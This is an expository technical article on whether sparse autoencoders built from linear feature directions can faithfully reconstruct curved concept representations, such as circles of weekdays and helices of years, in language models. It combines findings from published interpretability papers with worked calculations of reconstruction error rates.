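# Can sparse autoencoders, built from linear features, faithfully reconstruct curved representations?

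## Sparse autoencoders, curved representations and three meanings of "faithful"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can name. Each part is a fixed direction in a high-dimensional space, and the SAE reconstructs the activity by adding up a few of these directions in varying amounts. But many concepts in language models do not lie along a single direction. The days of the week lie on something like a loop, and the years of the twentieth century lie on a curve. Whether a sum of a few directions can reconstruct such shapes faithfully depends a good deal on what "faithfully" means.

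### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer updates these vectors, and the vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so you can think of it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. These numbers seldom mean anything individually, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-describes the activation in terms that might be meaningful.

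Call the activation $x$. The SAE's encoder is a single layer followed by a simple non-linearity:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code $z$ has $N$ entries, and $N$ is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions of $x$. A linear decoder then produces the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i v_i$$

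Each $i$ stands for one feature (papers also say "latent" or "atom"). A feature has a decoder direction $v_i$, which stays the same for every input once training ends, and an activation $z_i$, which is zero or positive and changes with the input. $N$ is the dictionary size. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so that most features stay at zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Alternatively, one can drop the penalty and fix the number $K$ of features that may be active at once, called the sparsity budget. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B, with as few as 64 active per token. Training usually holds every $v_i$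 at length one. Otherwise, as *Llama Scope* (2024) explains, the network could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate.

An SAE can combine straight feature directions to reconstruct a curve. If two features have perpendicular directions and their activations vary as $\cos t$ and $\sin t$, the reconstruction traces a quarter of a circle. The reconstruction must stay in the flat space that the active features span, and because activations are never negative, it can reach only a wedge of that space. To continue around the circle, the SAE has to use another feature.

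Five variants of this design recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

- L1, or "standard", uses the loss above, and the number of active features varies from input to input.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made it popular for language models, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) sums it up as choosing $K$ vectors out of the dictionary and taking their weighted sum.
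- BatchTopK ranks the values of a whole batch of $B$ activations together and keeps the top $KB$, so one input may use more than $K$ features and another fewer; in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training.
- JumpReLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each feature then no longer depends on what the others do, and for that reason *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) substitutes it for TopK once training is over.
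- Matryoshka arranges the features in nested groups, and its loss also counts the error that the smaller groups make on their own.

In a June 2024 replication, Anthropic found that TopK gave a clearly better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity than the L1 design.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for building SAEs this way rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form that later work cites. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and it represents several concepts at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The paper calls the concepts themselves "features", a word also used for the units that an SAE learns. This has caused a fair amount of confusion, so it helps to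 reserve "feature" for those units and to call the variables that the model represents "concepts".

The second half of the argument is superposition, the packing of more concepts into an activation space than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed it in a very small network that had to encode five concepts in two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was rare, the network stored more of them, in directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, where one concept's presence looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but rare concepts seldom occur together. If large models do the same, an activation is a sparse sum of directions from a set much larger than the number of dimensions, and an SAE with a large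 dictionary and a small sparsity budget is the natural tool for recovering those directions.

Researchers dispute how much of the linear representation hypothesis is a hypothesis in the scientific sense. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, that all concepts are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples: circles for days and months, spirals for numbers, and concentric shells for token position in an older, recurrent type of network. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the concept was not one of the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues propose stating the claim only for a specific model, place inside it, concept and dataset.

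One of their examples shows that whether a representation looks linear can depend on which concept researchers test. A network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello represents the board internally, and it linearly encodes whether a stone is "mine" or "yours" rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe (a linear readout that researchers fit to the activations) distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99 percent accuracy, while the same kind of probe distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy.

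Lee and colleagues list SAEs among the methods that researchers use the hypothesis to justify, usually without testing it in the setting at hand. Where the hypothesis fails, findings obtained with an SAE remain valid as observations, but there is less reason to expect each feature to match one concept.

### Curves that still count as linear

A circle of weekdays refutes the strong hypothesis if "linear" means "one-dimensional". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported such circles. Chris Olah later argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this reading had always conflated two claims. He wanted to keep the claim that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, neither of which requires a concept to be one-dimensional.

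A circle in a plane meets both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from the centre. Moving outwards along the ray for Tuesday represents Tuesday more strongly, while moving around the circle changes the day. As long as the plane is nearly at right angles to the directions of other concepts, the model can add the day to whatever else it represents. The concentric shells in recurrent networks do seem to be a violation, because their distance from the centre carries part of the meaning and so cannot also represent intensity.

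This wider sense of "linear" lets the hypothesis include multidimensional concepts, but it doesn't solve the problem they pose for an SAE's dictionary. Olah describes a multidimensional concept as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones, with no ray more special than the next, while an SAE has to choose a finite number of directions. He also suggests a way to tell a real continuum from a few directions that happen to occur together: if the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the continuum is the better description. Olah presented these ideas in informal notes and doubted that his definitions would last.

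Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into mathematics. They write an activation as a sum over the concepts present in the input:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input text, $\rho_f$ is the strength of concept $f$, and $v_f$ is a unit vector that can vary within a subspace belonging to that concept. The ordinary hypothesis is the special case where $v_f$ is fixed. In this framework, a concept is a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year, where the distance between two dates is the shortest way round the calendar.

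If values and vectors match one to one and continuously, the vectors form a shape with the same topology as the concept, so an interval gives a curve and a cycle gives a loop. If, in addition, the cosine similarity of two nearby vectors depends only on the squared distance between their values and falls as that distance grows, then length along the shape is proportional to length in the concept. Straight-line distance through activation space need not be proportional to length in the concept, so one has to measure along the curve. The literature calls such a shape a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface on which the activations for one concept lie at least approximately.

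Their data fit the first assumption well, but fit the second only after the years were rescaled. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the order of the years 1900 to 1999 closely matched their order along the curve, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on one measure and over 0.99 on another. Distances did not match at first, because recent years lay further apart than older ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, distances along the curve and distances in the concept correlated at 0.99. They chose that scale after the plain one had failed, so the correlation is evidence of a good fit but not of a successful prediction. The distance estimates also depend on linking each point to its nearest neighbours, and false shortcuts can distort them, so the links often need pruning by hand. The activations for the years had already passed through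 an SAE, which Engels and colleagues had used to isolate them, and the curve was still recognisable in the SAE's output.

### How many dimensions a curve needs

The intrinsic dimension $d$ of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The embedding dimension $m$ is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold.

- A circle, $(\cos t, \sin t)$, has $d = 1$, because the angle $t$ fixes the point, and $m = 2$, because the circle fills out a plane.
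- A helix, $(\cos t, \sin t, ct)$, also has $d = 1$, but it climbs out of the plane, so $m = 3$.
- The surface of a sphere has $d = 2$ (latitude and longitude) and $m = 3$.

For an SAE, $m$ is the number that matters, because the decoder adds up directions and it takes at least $m$ of them to span a space containing the manifold, however simple the underlying concept. Bhalla and colleagues also use embedding dimension to extend superposition to manifolds. They treat an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, with superposition arising when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation space.

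Modell and colleagues suggest that a model may use many dimensions for a one-dimensional concept because this lets the next layer read off more functions of the concept with a linear operation. Suppose the concept is a number $z$ between 0 and 1. If later layers need only $z$ itself, an arc in a plane is enough. If they need every polynomial in $z$ up to degree $p$, the arrangement that Modell and colleagues construct curves the interval through $p + 2$ dimensions. This is only a plausibility argument and doesn't establish which functions real models need, but it fits the plots. In Mistral 7B, another openly available language model, the days and months look like circles when plotted in two dimensions, but a three-dimensional plot shows that the loops also rise and fall along the third. Two is therefore only a lower bound on the embedding dimension for the days of the week.

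### Evidence that language models use curved representations

Bhalla and colleagues provide the broadest set of examples in one language model. They wrote sentence templates in which little besides one concept changes, ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and plotted the activations along the leading ones. They also used five of the concepts to test the model's behaviour.

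| Concept | Template | Samples | Shape, as Bhalla and colleagues list it | Output words tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | circle | Monday to Sunday |
| Years | "The date is [year]" | 199 | helix | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| Colours | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid | red to purple |
| Temperature | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line | freezing to burning |
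| Age | "They are [number] years old." | 99 | line | young, middle, old, elderly |

In every case neighbouring points had similar meanings. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running in a circle and lightness as the other dimension. Temperature and age are listed as lines, so they are better evidence for continuity than for curvature. Because the templates keep almost everything except the concept fixed, the leading PCA directions are almost certain to show it. The plots show the concept's shape, but not how much it contributes to activations in ordinary text.

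A shape in a plot might be a by-product that the model never uses, so Bhalla and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model's activations. They kept enough principal components to cover 90 percent of the variance, divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 equal bins, and computed the centre of each bin. They then placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight segment between each centre and the next. For each point, they took the displacement from the manifold's mean, mapped it back into activation space, and added it to the layer-19 activation of a prompt from the middle of the range. They let the model continue and recorded the probabilities of the words in the last column. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. For temperature, probability shifted along the scale from "freezing" towards "burning".

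This is good evidence that later layers respond to position along the path. It is weaker evidence that the curvature matters, because a path made of short straight steps could give smooth output even if one long straight line would have worked as well. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* compares curved and straight paths in a toy setting. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bhalla and colleagues did much of their work, trained a small network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's representations of the car's position formed a string-like curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the images became garbled, and some lines crossed another part of the curve, which made the car jump to an unrelated place.

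Goodfire also lists many other cases, including a curve that tracks how many characters a line of text already contains. Bhalla and colleagues say the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations seem to lie. No one has established that these structures are smooth manifolds in the strict mathematical sense. This is a working assumption, and a finite sample of 99 or 420 points could not confirm or refute it.

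### Three tests of faithfulness

Suppose that the days of the week form a perfect circle around $b$, and that an SAE has learned seven features, each of which points at one day and is the only feature active on that day. Whether this is a faithful account of the circle depends on the test.

The usual test is reconstruction error. Researchers often report it as variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that $\hat{x}$ reproduces, and Bhalla and colleagues set 0.85 as the threshold for their main analysis. The seven features have zero error, since they reconstruct each day exactly where it was. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE which reconstructs well must preserve the geometry. This must be true at zero error, but it is less certain when some error remains, because the score is an average over all kinds of text and a concept that appears in few tokens barely affects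 it. The missing 15 percent may also contain the small bends that distinguish one value from the next. Olah warned against treating whatever lies beyond the first few principal components as noise, because it may be essential to getting the distances right.

A stricter test asks for a compact group of features. In the definition of Bhalla and colleagues, an SAE captures a manifold if there is one fixed set $S$ of features, no larger than the embedding dimension, such that

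$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, v_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

with the bias $b$ already subtracted from $x$. The same few features must serve everywhere on the manifold. Our seven weekday features fail, since any two or three of them reproduce two or three days and nothing else. (Because activations cannot be negative, a circle centred on $b$ takes three directions and not two, so "about as many as the embedding dimension" is a fairer standard than the exact number.) Modell and colleagues conjecture that the sparsity penalty pushes SAEs towards something like the failing solution, with dictionary directions strung out along the curve.

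The remaining test has two separate parts, whether a person can read the geometry from the features and whether they can use it to intervene. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe can show, from its use by the rest of the model, which requires an intervention to show. With the weekday features, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" would be correct, but a list of labels doesn't show that Tuesday is next to Wednesday. Only the angles between the decoder directions encode that order. Someone who turned up "Wednesday" without turning down "Tuesday" would push the activation off the circle.

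Real features are less tidy. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire", and lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct it. The features' automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", tokens starting with "Mor", the word "correlation" and boundaries between XML tags, so few people would guess from the labels that the curve represents rhyme.

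A compact group of features also doesn't guarantee that each feature makes sense on its own. If the seven weekday features are replaced with three, spaced evenly around the circle, the SAE captures the manifold, but each feature is active on four or five days of the week. A researcher who saw only one of them, active from Friday to Tuesday, would have little reason to suspect a circle.

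## Theory: how closely a sparse sum of fixed directions can follow a curve

The linear decoder causes no error in reconstructing a curved representation when enough features can be active at once. Errors appear when the sparsity budget $K$ is smaller than the embedding dimension $m$, or when the encoder cannot compute the activations that the decoder needs. How fast these errors shrink as the dictionary grows depends mostly on the intrinsic dimension $d$.

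A circle illustrates most of this with a simple formula for every quantity. The numbers for the circle, and for a second loop later in the section, are original calculations, not published results. They assume that the data points are spread evenly around the loop and that the bias $b$ has already been subtracted.

### Exact reconstruction with enough features

Take a manifold that lies in an $m$-dimensional subspace, and choose $m$ perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ that span the subspace. Every point on the manifold is a sum $x = \sum_j c_j u_j$, where $c_j = u_j \cdot x$ is the coordinate along axis $j$. Coordinates can be negative and activations cannot, so the SAE needs two features per axis, one pointing along $u_j$ and one along $-u_j$:

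$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(c_j)\,u_j + \mathrm{ReLU}(-c_j)\,(-u_j)\Big]$$

At least one feature of each pair is always zero, so $2m$ features reconstruct the manifold exactly with at most $m$ of them active. The shape of the manifold never enters the argument. It can bend, twist or cross itself, as long as it stays in the subspace. Each activation is also just the ReLU of a dot product with $x$, so the SAE's one-layer encoder can compute it without error. (If the flat space containing the manifold misses $b$, the SAE needs one more feature to reach it, and one more active slot.)

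For the unit circle $x(t) = (\cos t, \sin t)$ this gives four features, pointing east, north, west and south. At 30 degrees the east feature has activation 0.866, the north feature has 0.5, and the other two are off.

Three features are enough if all three may be active. Space their directions 120 degrees apart, at angles $\theta_i$, and set

$$z_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(1 + \cos(t - \theta_i)\big)$$

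The three directions sum to zero, so the constant parts cancel and the cosine parts add up to $x$. The dictionary has one fewer feature, but the code is less sparse.

An activation carries many concepts at once, and they all share the SAE's limited number of active features. That limit is 64 in some of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, and a circle alone needs two. How many features one concept gets depends on everything else in the token, so it matters what happens when a manifold gets fewer than $m$.

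### A circle with $N$ directions

Start with a budget of one. Place $N$ feature directions evenly around the circle and let only the nearest one be active. If the point lies at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$ and the part left over has length $\sin\varphi$. The angle varies evenly between $-\pi/N$ and $\pi/N$, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}$$

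The mean squared error is 0.050 for 8 directions and 0.0057 for 24. The circle's total variance is 1, so eight features that are never active together explain 95 percent of it. That is well above the 85 percent threshold that Bhalla and colleagues set for a whole SAE.

Now allow two active features, the ones on either side of the point. Let $\alpha = 2\pi/N$ be the angle between neighbouring directions, and let $\varphi$ be the angle from the first neighbour towards the second. Solving two equations in two unknowns gives

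$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\alpha - \varphi)}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha}$$

Both are non-negative, and the error is zero for every $N$ from 3 upwards. More directions can't improve a perfect reconstruction, but they do change how large the activations have to be. Averaged around the circle, the sum of the two activations is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}$$

which is 1.273 for 4 directions, 1.055 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It can't go below 1, because the steps that add up to a vector of length 1 must have a total length of at least 1. Two directions that lie far apart partly cancel each other, and a small angle between them reduces the waste.

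The L1 penalty is $\lambda$ times this sum, so it favours more directions even when the reconstruction is already perfect. Going from 4 directions to 8 reduces the penalty by 17 percent, and going from 8 to 24 reduces it by about another 5 percent. More directions bring no such benefit in a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations. In a real dictionary, the extra features could instead represent other concepts, so the lower penalty has to be weighed against that use.

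### What a one-layer encoder can compute

The calculation for two active features assumed an ideal encoder that always finds the best activations. An SAE's encoder has only one layer, which matters a great deal on the circle.

If $t$ is the angle of the point $x$ from a feature's direction, the feature's ideal activation is $\sin(\alpha - |t|)/\sin\alpha$ until the point reaches the next direction on either side, and zero beyond that. With four directions, $\alpha$ is 90 degrees and the formula simplifies to $\cos t$, the dot product of $x$ with the feature's direction. A ReLU encoder computes this activation exactly. With more than four directions, the activation has a sharp corner at $t = 0$, where its slope (per radian) jumps from $+1$ to $-1$ for $N = 8$ and from $+3.7$ to $-3.7$ for $N = 24$.

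A one-layer encoder cannot produce that corner. Before the non-linearity, the encoder computes an affine function of $x$ (a linear function plus a constant), which on the circle is a smooth wave $A\cos(t - t_0) + B$. ReLU adds a corner only where the wave crosses zero. TopK and JumpReLU can cut the wave off at a higher value, but the values they keep still follow the same wave. So none of the five SAE variants can match the ideal activations when there are more than four evenly spaced directions.

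Suppose that the two nearest features are active and every feature uses the same gain $A$ and offset $B$. The fourth column below gives the resulting error for the best choice of $A$ and $B$.

| Directions $N$ | Error, one active | Error, two active, ideal encoder | Error, two active, one-layer encoder | Mean sum of activations, two active, ideal encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 | 1.273 |
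| 8 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.009 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.0057 | 0 | 0.0044 | 1.006 |

At 24 directions, a second active feature removes only about a quarter of the error. To move the reconstruction smoothly from one direction to the next, the activations have to change steeply over 15 degrees. But such steep changes make the reconstruction too long halfway between two features. The best compromise uses gentler changes, so the reconstruction lags behind the point as it moves.

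The one-layer encoder can avoid this error if more features are allowed to be active. For any even $N$, the activations $\tfrac{4}{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i \cdot x)$ reconstruct the circle exactly, but about half of the $N$ features are active at every point. The mean sum of activations is $4/\pi$, or about 1.273, for every even $N$, so the L1 saving disappears. Alternatively, the SAE can use only four directions for the circle. A larger dictionary therefore never has to increase the error.

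Training may still not favour the four-feature solution. With eight directions and a plain ReLU encoder whose features switch off 45 degrees from their own direction, the error is 0.009 and the mean sum of activations is about 1.05. The four-feature code has no error but a sum of 1.273. For a circle of radius 1, the eight-feature code has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.04. An L1 SAE that minimises its training loss can therefore use more features than it needs and reconstruct the circle less accurately.

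Bhalla and colleagues' theorem on when a small group of features recovers a manifold's subspace uses the decoder directions from a trained SAE, but it replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks directions one at a time and recomputes the coefficients after each pick. The guarantee therefore covers what the directions could do with a better encoder. On the circle, the SAE's actual encoder does noticeably worse with the same directions.

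### When the budget is smaller than the embedding dimension

The circle is an unusually easy case for a budget of two, because two is also its embedding dimension. Most curves leave every plane sooner or later. To see what happens then, take a smooth curve and describe it near a point $x_0$. Let $s$ be the distance along the curve from $x_0$, $T$ the unit tangent, $n$ the unit vector towards which the curve bends, and $\kappa$ the curvature (one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at that point). Then

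$$x(s) = x_0 + s\,T + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2\, n + \text{terms of order } s^3$$

Two active features can span $x_0$ and $T$, so they can match the first two terms. The remaining error is half the curvature times the squared distance from $x_0$. The tangent therefore approximates the curve very well near $x_0$ but quickly becomes a poor approximation farther away. With curvature 1, the error is 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.2.

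The tangent plane of a $d$-dimensional manifold has $d$ directions, but an SAE needs $d + 1$ active features to follow it, because every sum of features starts from $b$ and the tangent plane usually doesn't pass through $b$. The features can point at $d + 1$ corners surrounding a small patch of the manifold instead of along the tangent plane. Non-negative activations can then reach every point of the flat patch between the corners.

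Only the part of the bend that lies outside the span of the active features causes error. The circle was reconstructed exactly because it bends towards its centre, in the direction $n = -x_0$, which the active features already span. The same applies to a sphere centred on $b$. A small circle is therefore as easy to reconstruct as a large one, and high curvature alone doesn't make a manifold hard for an SAE.

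For a case where the residual does appear, take a loop that winds once around one plane while it winds twice around another:

$$y(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t)$$

The loop has $d = 1$ and $m = 4$, and all its points have length 1. Eight features, one along each positive and negative axis, would reconstruct it exactly with up to four active. The errors below are instead for $N$ directions spaced evenly along the loop, with an ideal encoder and only one or two active features. With one active feature, the mean squared error is 0.118 for 8 directions and 0.014 for 24. With two adjacent features active, it is 0.009 for 8 and 0.00009 for 24. Tripling the number of directions divides the error by about 8 with one active feature and by about 100 with two.

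Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, build their account of SAE error on the same second-order term and ask how large a budget must be to remove it. A $d$-dimensional manifold can bend in at most $d(d+1)/2$ independent directions at a point, one for each pair of tangent directions, counting pairs of a direction with itself. Together with the tangent directions that makes

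$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

which is 2 for $d = 1$, 14 for $d = 4$ and 152 for $d = 16$. (An SAE may need one more, again because the sum has to start from $b$.) A budget above this number leaves only errors of third order and higher. A curve reaches that point with two or three active features, while a 16-dimensional manifold would need far more than the 64 of a typical sparse SAE. The count is an upper limit, though. A manifold with a small embedding dimension has nowhere to bend in that many directions, and $m$ active features are always enough.

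### How fast the error falls as the dictionary grows

With more features, the patches are smaller, so the manifold bends away less within each one. Suppose $N$ patches of radius $r$ cover a $d$-dimensional manifold. Each patch has volume proportional to $r^d$, and the total volume is fixed, so $r$ is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$.

If only one feature is active per patch, the reconstruction is roughly a fixed point and the error is a distance of order $r$. The squared error is then

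$$r^2 \propto N^{-2/d}$$

If $d + 1$ features are active and reconstruct a flat patch, the error is the second-order residual, of order $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$. Squaring it gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\kappa^2 r^4 \propto \kappa^2 N^{-4/d}$$

Each flat patch takes $d + 1$ features instead of one, which changes the constant but not the exponent. Curvature also affects only the constant. Intrinsic dimension has a drastic effect because it sets the exponent.

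| Intrinsic dimension $d$ | One direction: doubling $N$ multiplies the error by | One direction: growth in $N$ for a tenfold smaller error | Tangent patch: doubling $N$ multiplies the error by | Tangent patch: growth in $N$ for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.2 times | 0.06 | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 0.71 | 100 times | 0.50 | 10 times |
| 16 | 0.92 | 100 million times | 0.84 | 10,000 times |

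A small dictionary can cover a one-dimensional concept such as the year, whether with tangent patches or single directions. But at intrinsic dimension $d = 16$, making the dictionary 64 times larger reduces the error only to about 35 percent of its original value with tangent patches and about 59 percent with single directions. Zaher and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26 for the activations as a whole at six layers of two Google language models, so 16 is a plausible value.

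These rates depend on several assumptions, most of which real SAEs probably violate to some degree. The manifold must be smooth and finite in size, with bounded curvature. The patches must be small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature, so the rates may not hold for a dictionary that uses only a handful of features for a concept. The directions must be placed where they reduce the error most, and an ideal encoder must activate the right ones. The assumption of an ideal encoder is a strong one, since in the table for the circle, the one-layer encoder with two active features and 24 directions had an error much closer to the one-direction error than to the tangent-patch error of zero.

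The argument also treats distance from $b$ like any other direction, even though a single feature covers a whole ray from $b$, since its activation can take any positive value. If one dimension of the manifold is the intensity of a concept, so that the manifold extends along rays from $b$, that dimension needs no extra features and the exponents depend on $d - 1$.

### How the rates compare with proven results

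The covering argument is only a sketch, but researchers worked out rigorous versions well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, studied two methods that resemble the two cases above. K-means approximates a dataset with $k$ points and assigns each data point to the nearest one. K-flats uses $k$ planes of dimension $d$ instead of points. For both, the error is the expected squared distance from a data point to its approximation.

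For k-means they assume a smooth, compact $d$-dimensional manifold and data with a density $p$ on it. With the best choice of points on the manifold, the error $E_k$ satisfies

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} E_k \cdot k^{2/d} = C\left\{\int p^{\,d/(d+2)}\right\}^{(d+2)/d}$$

where $C$ depends only on $d$. This confirms the exponent $2/d$, and it also allows a check on the circle. In one dimension $C$ is $1/12$, and an even density on a circle of length $2\pi$ makes the right-hand side $\pi^2/3$. That is the constant found earlier for one active feature. K-means uses fixed points and an SAE uses rays, but on a unit circle the difference disappears as the patches become small.

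The k-flats result needs stronger smoothness assumptions, including a bound on how sharply the tangent planes turn. Canas and colleagues prove that with $n$ training samples and a number of planes $k$ proportional to $n^{d/(2(d+4))}$, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. Eliminating $n$ gives a bound proportional to $k^{-4/d}$, as in the covering argument. This is an upper bound, whereas for k-means in ordinary flat space the exponent is known to be exact once $k$ is large.

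The bounds depend on the manifold's intrinsic dimension and not on the dimension of the surrounding space, so the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama activation don't affect the exponent. The bounds also depend on curvature integrated over the whole manifold, so a small region with a very sharp bend raises the average error only a little, although the error within that region may be large.

K-flats is still more flexible than an SAE, because each plane has its own position and directions, and coordinates along it can be negative. In *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009) studied a method that is closer to an SAE because it represents each data point as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a shared dictionary. They call the vectors anchor points and require the weights to sum to 1.

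Their definition of a smooth manifold includes the second-order residual. It requires that around any point $x$ there be $d$ directions such that the distance from another point $x'$ to the plane they span through $x$ is at most a constant times $\|x' - x\|^{1+p}$, where $p = 1$ for manifolds with well-defined curvature. They also use the fact that the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover a compact manifold grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-d}$. Their theorem then guarantees a dictionary with an approximation error of order $\varepsilon^2$ and at most $d + 1$ anchor points per ball, the same number that an SAE needs for a flat patch. For a dictionary of size $N$, the error is of order $N^{-2/d}$, so the squared error is again of order $N^{-4/d}$.

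The theorem shows that a good dictionary and good weights exist, but not that a sparsity penalty will find them, and Yu and colleagues stress that sparse weights need not be local. They showed the difference on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, where points on neighbouring layers are close in space but far apart along the sheet. They used 128 anchor points and tried to learn a function on the sheet from 500 labelled examples. When they chose the weights with a plain sparsity penalty, anchor points far from the data point received non-zero weights, and the learned function had a root mean squared error of 4.39. With a penalty that grew with each anchor point's distance from the data point, the error was 0.50. When each method also learned its own anchor points, the error was 4.66 with the plain penalty and 0.20 with the distance-based one.

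That experiment measured how well a linear model could predict the function from the weights, so it is not direct evidence about reconstruction. It also allowed negative weights, which SAEs do not. On the circle, an L1 penalty does favour nearby directions if every direction has length one and no activation is negative. Reconstructing a point with two features at 60 degrees on either side requires a total activation of 2, while two features at 15 degrees require 1.04. A TopK SAE does not favour nearby directions in this way, because if two distant features reconstruct a point exactly, replacing them with two nearby ones does not lower the loss.

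A year later, *Improved Local Coordinate Coding using Local Tangents* (2010) extended the method by storing tangent directions along with the anchor points, which improves the approximation. An ordinary SAE does not store tangents separately, so it has to build every flat patch from one kind of feature.

### Whether any error survives an unlimited dictionary

In one part of their paper, Zaher and colleagues make the stronger claim that if $K$ is below $d + d(d+1)/2$, no combination of $K$ features can represent the second-order residual, so it remains even with infinitely many features. If so, curvature would impose a loss floor, an error that no larger dictionary could remove at that sparsity.

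For a single compact manifold and an ideal encoder, the covering argument contradicts this. Any fixed flat patch misses some of the curve, but the residual is proportional to the square of the patch's size, and patches shrink as the dictionary grows. The error tends to zero even with a budget of one, though at the slower rate of $N^{-2/d}$. Zaher and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they say the residual shrinks slowly over the dictionary sizes researchers can train and leave the limit of infinite size open. That weaker claim is compatible with the covering rates.

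On a plot covering the usual range of dictionary sizes, a slow decline in error can be hard to distinguish from a floor, especially when many concepts share one budget of active features. Suppose an activation is the sum of points from 20 two-dimensional manifolds. If the budget allows three active features for each manifold, 60 in all, tangent patches can follow every manifold separately, and the relevant intrinsic dimension is 2. If the budget is much smaller, single features must represent combinations of values from several manifolds. In the extreme case of one active feature, the relevant dimension is the sum over all the manifolds, 40. The error then falls as $N^{-1/20}$, so a dictionary 64 times larger reduces it by only 19 percent.

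Limited training data can have a similar effect. The covering rates assume that every feature is placed optimally, but an SAE has to learn the placement from examples. Canas and colleagues illustrate this with two random training points on a 100-dimensional sphere. A single k-means centre halfway between them has an expected squared distance of about 1.5 to a new point on the sphere. Two centres, one on each training point, fit the training data perfectly, but the expected squared distance from a new point to the nearest centre is about 2.

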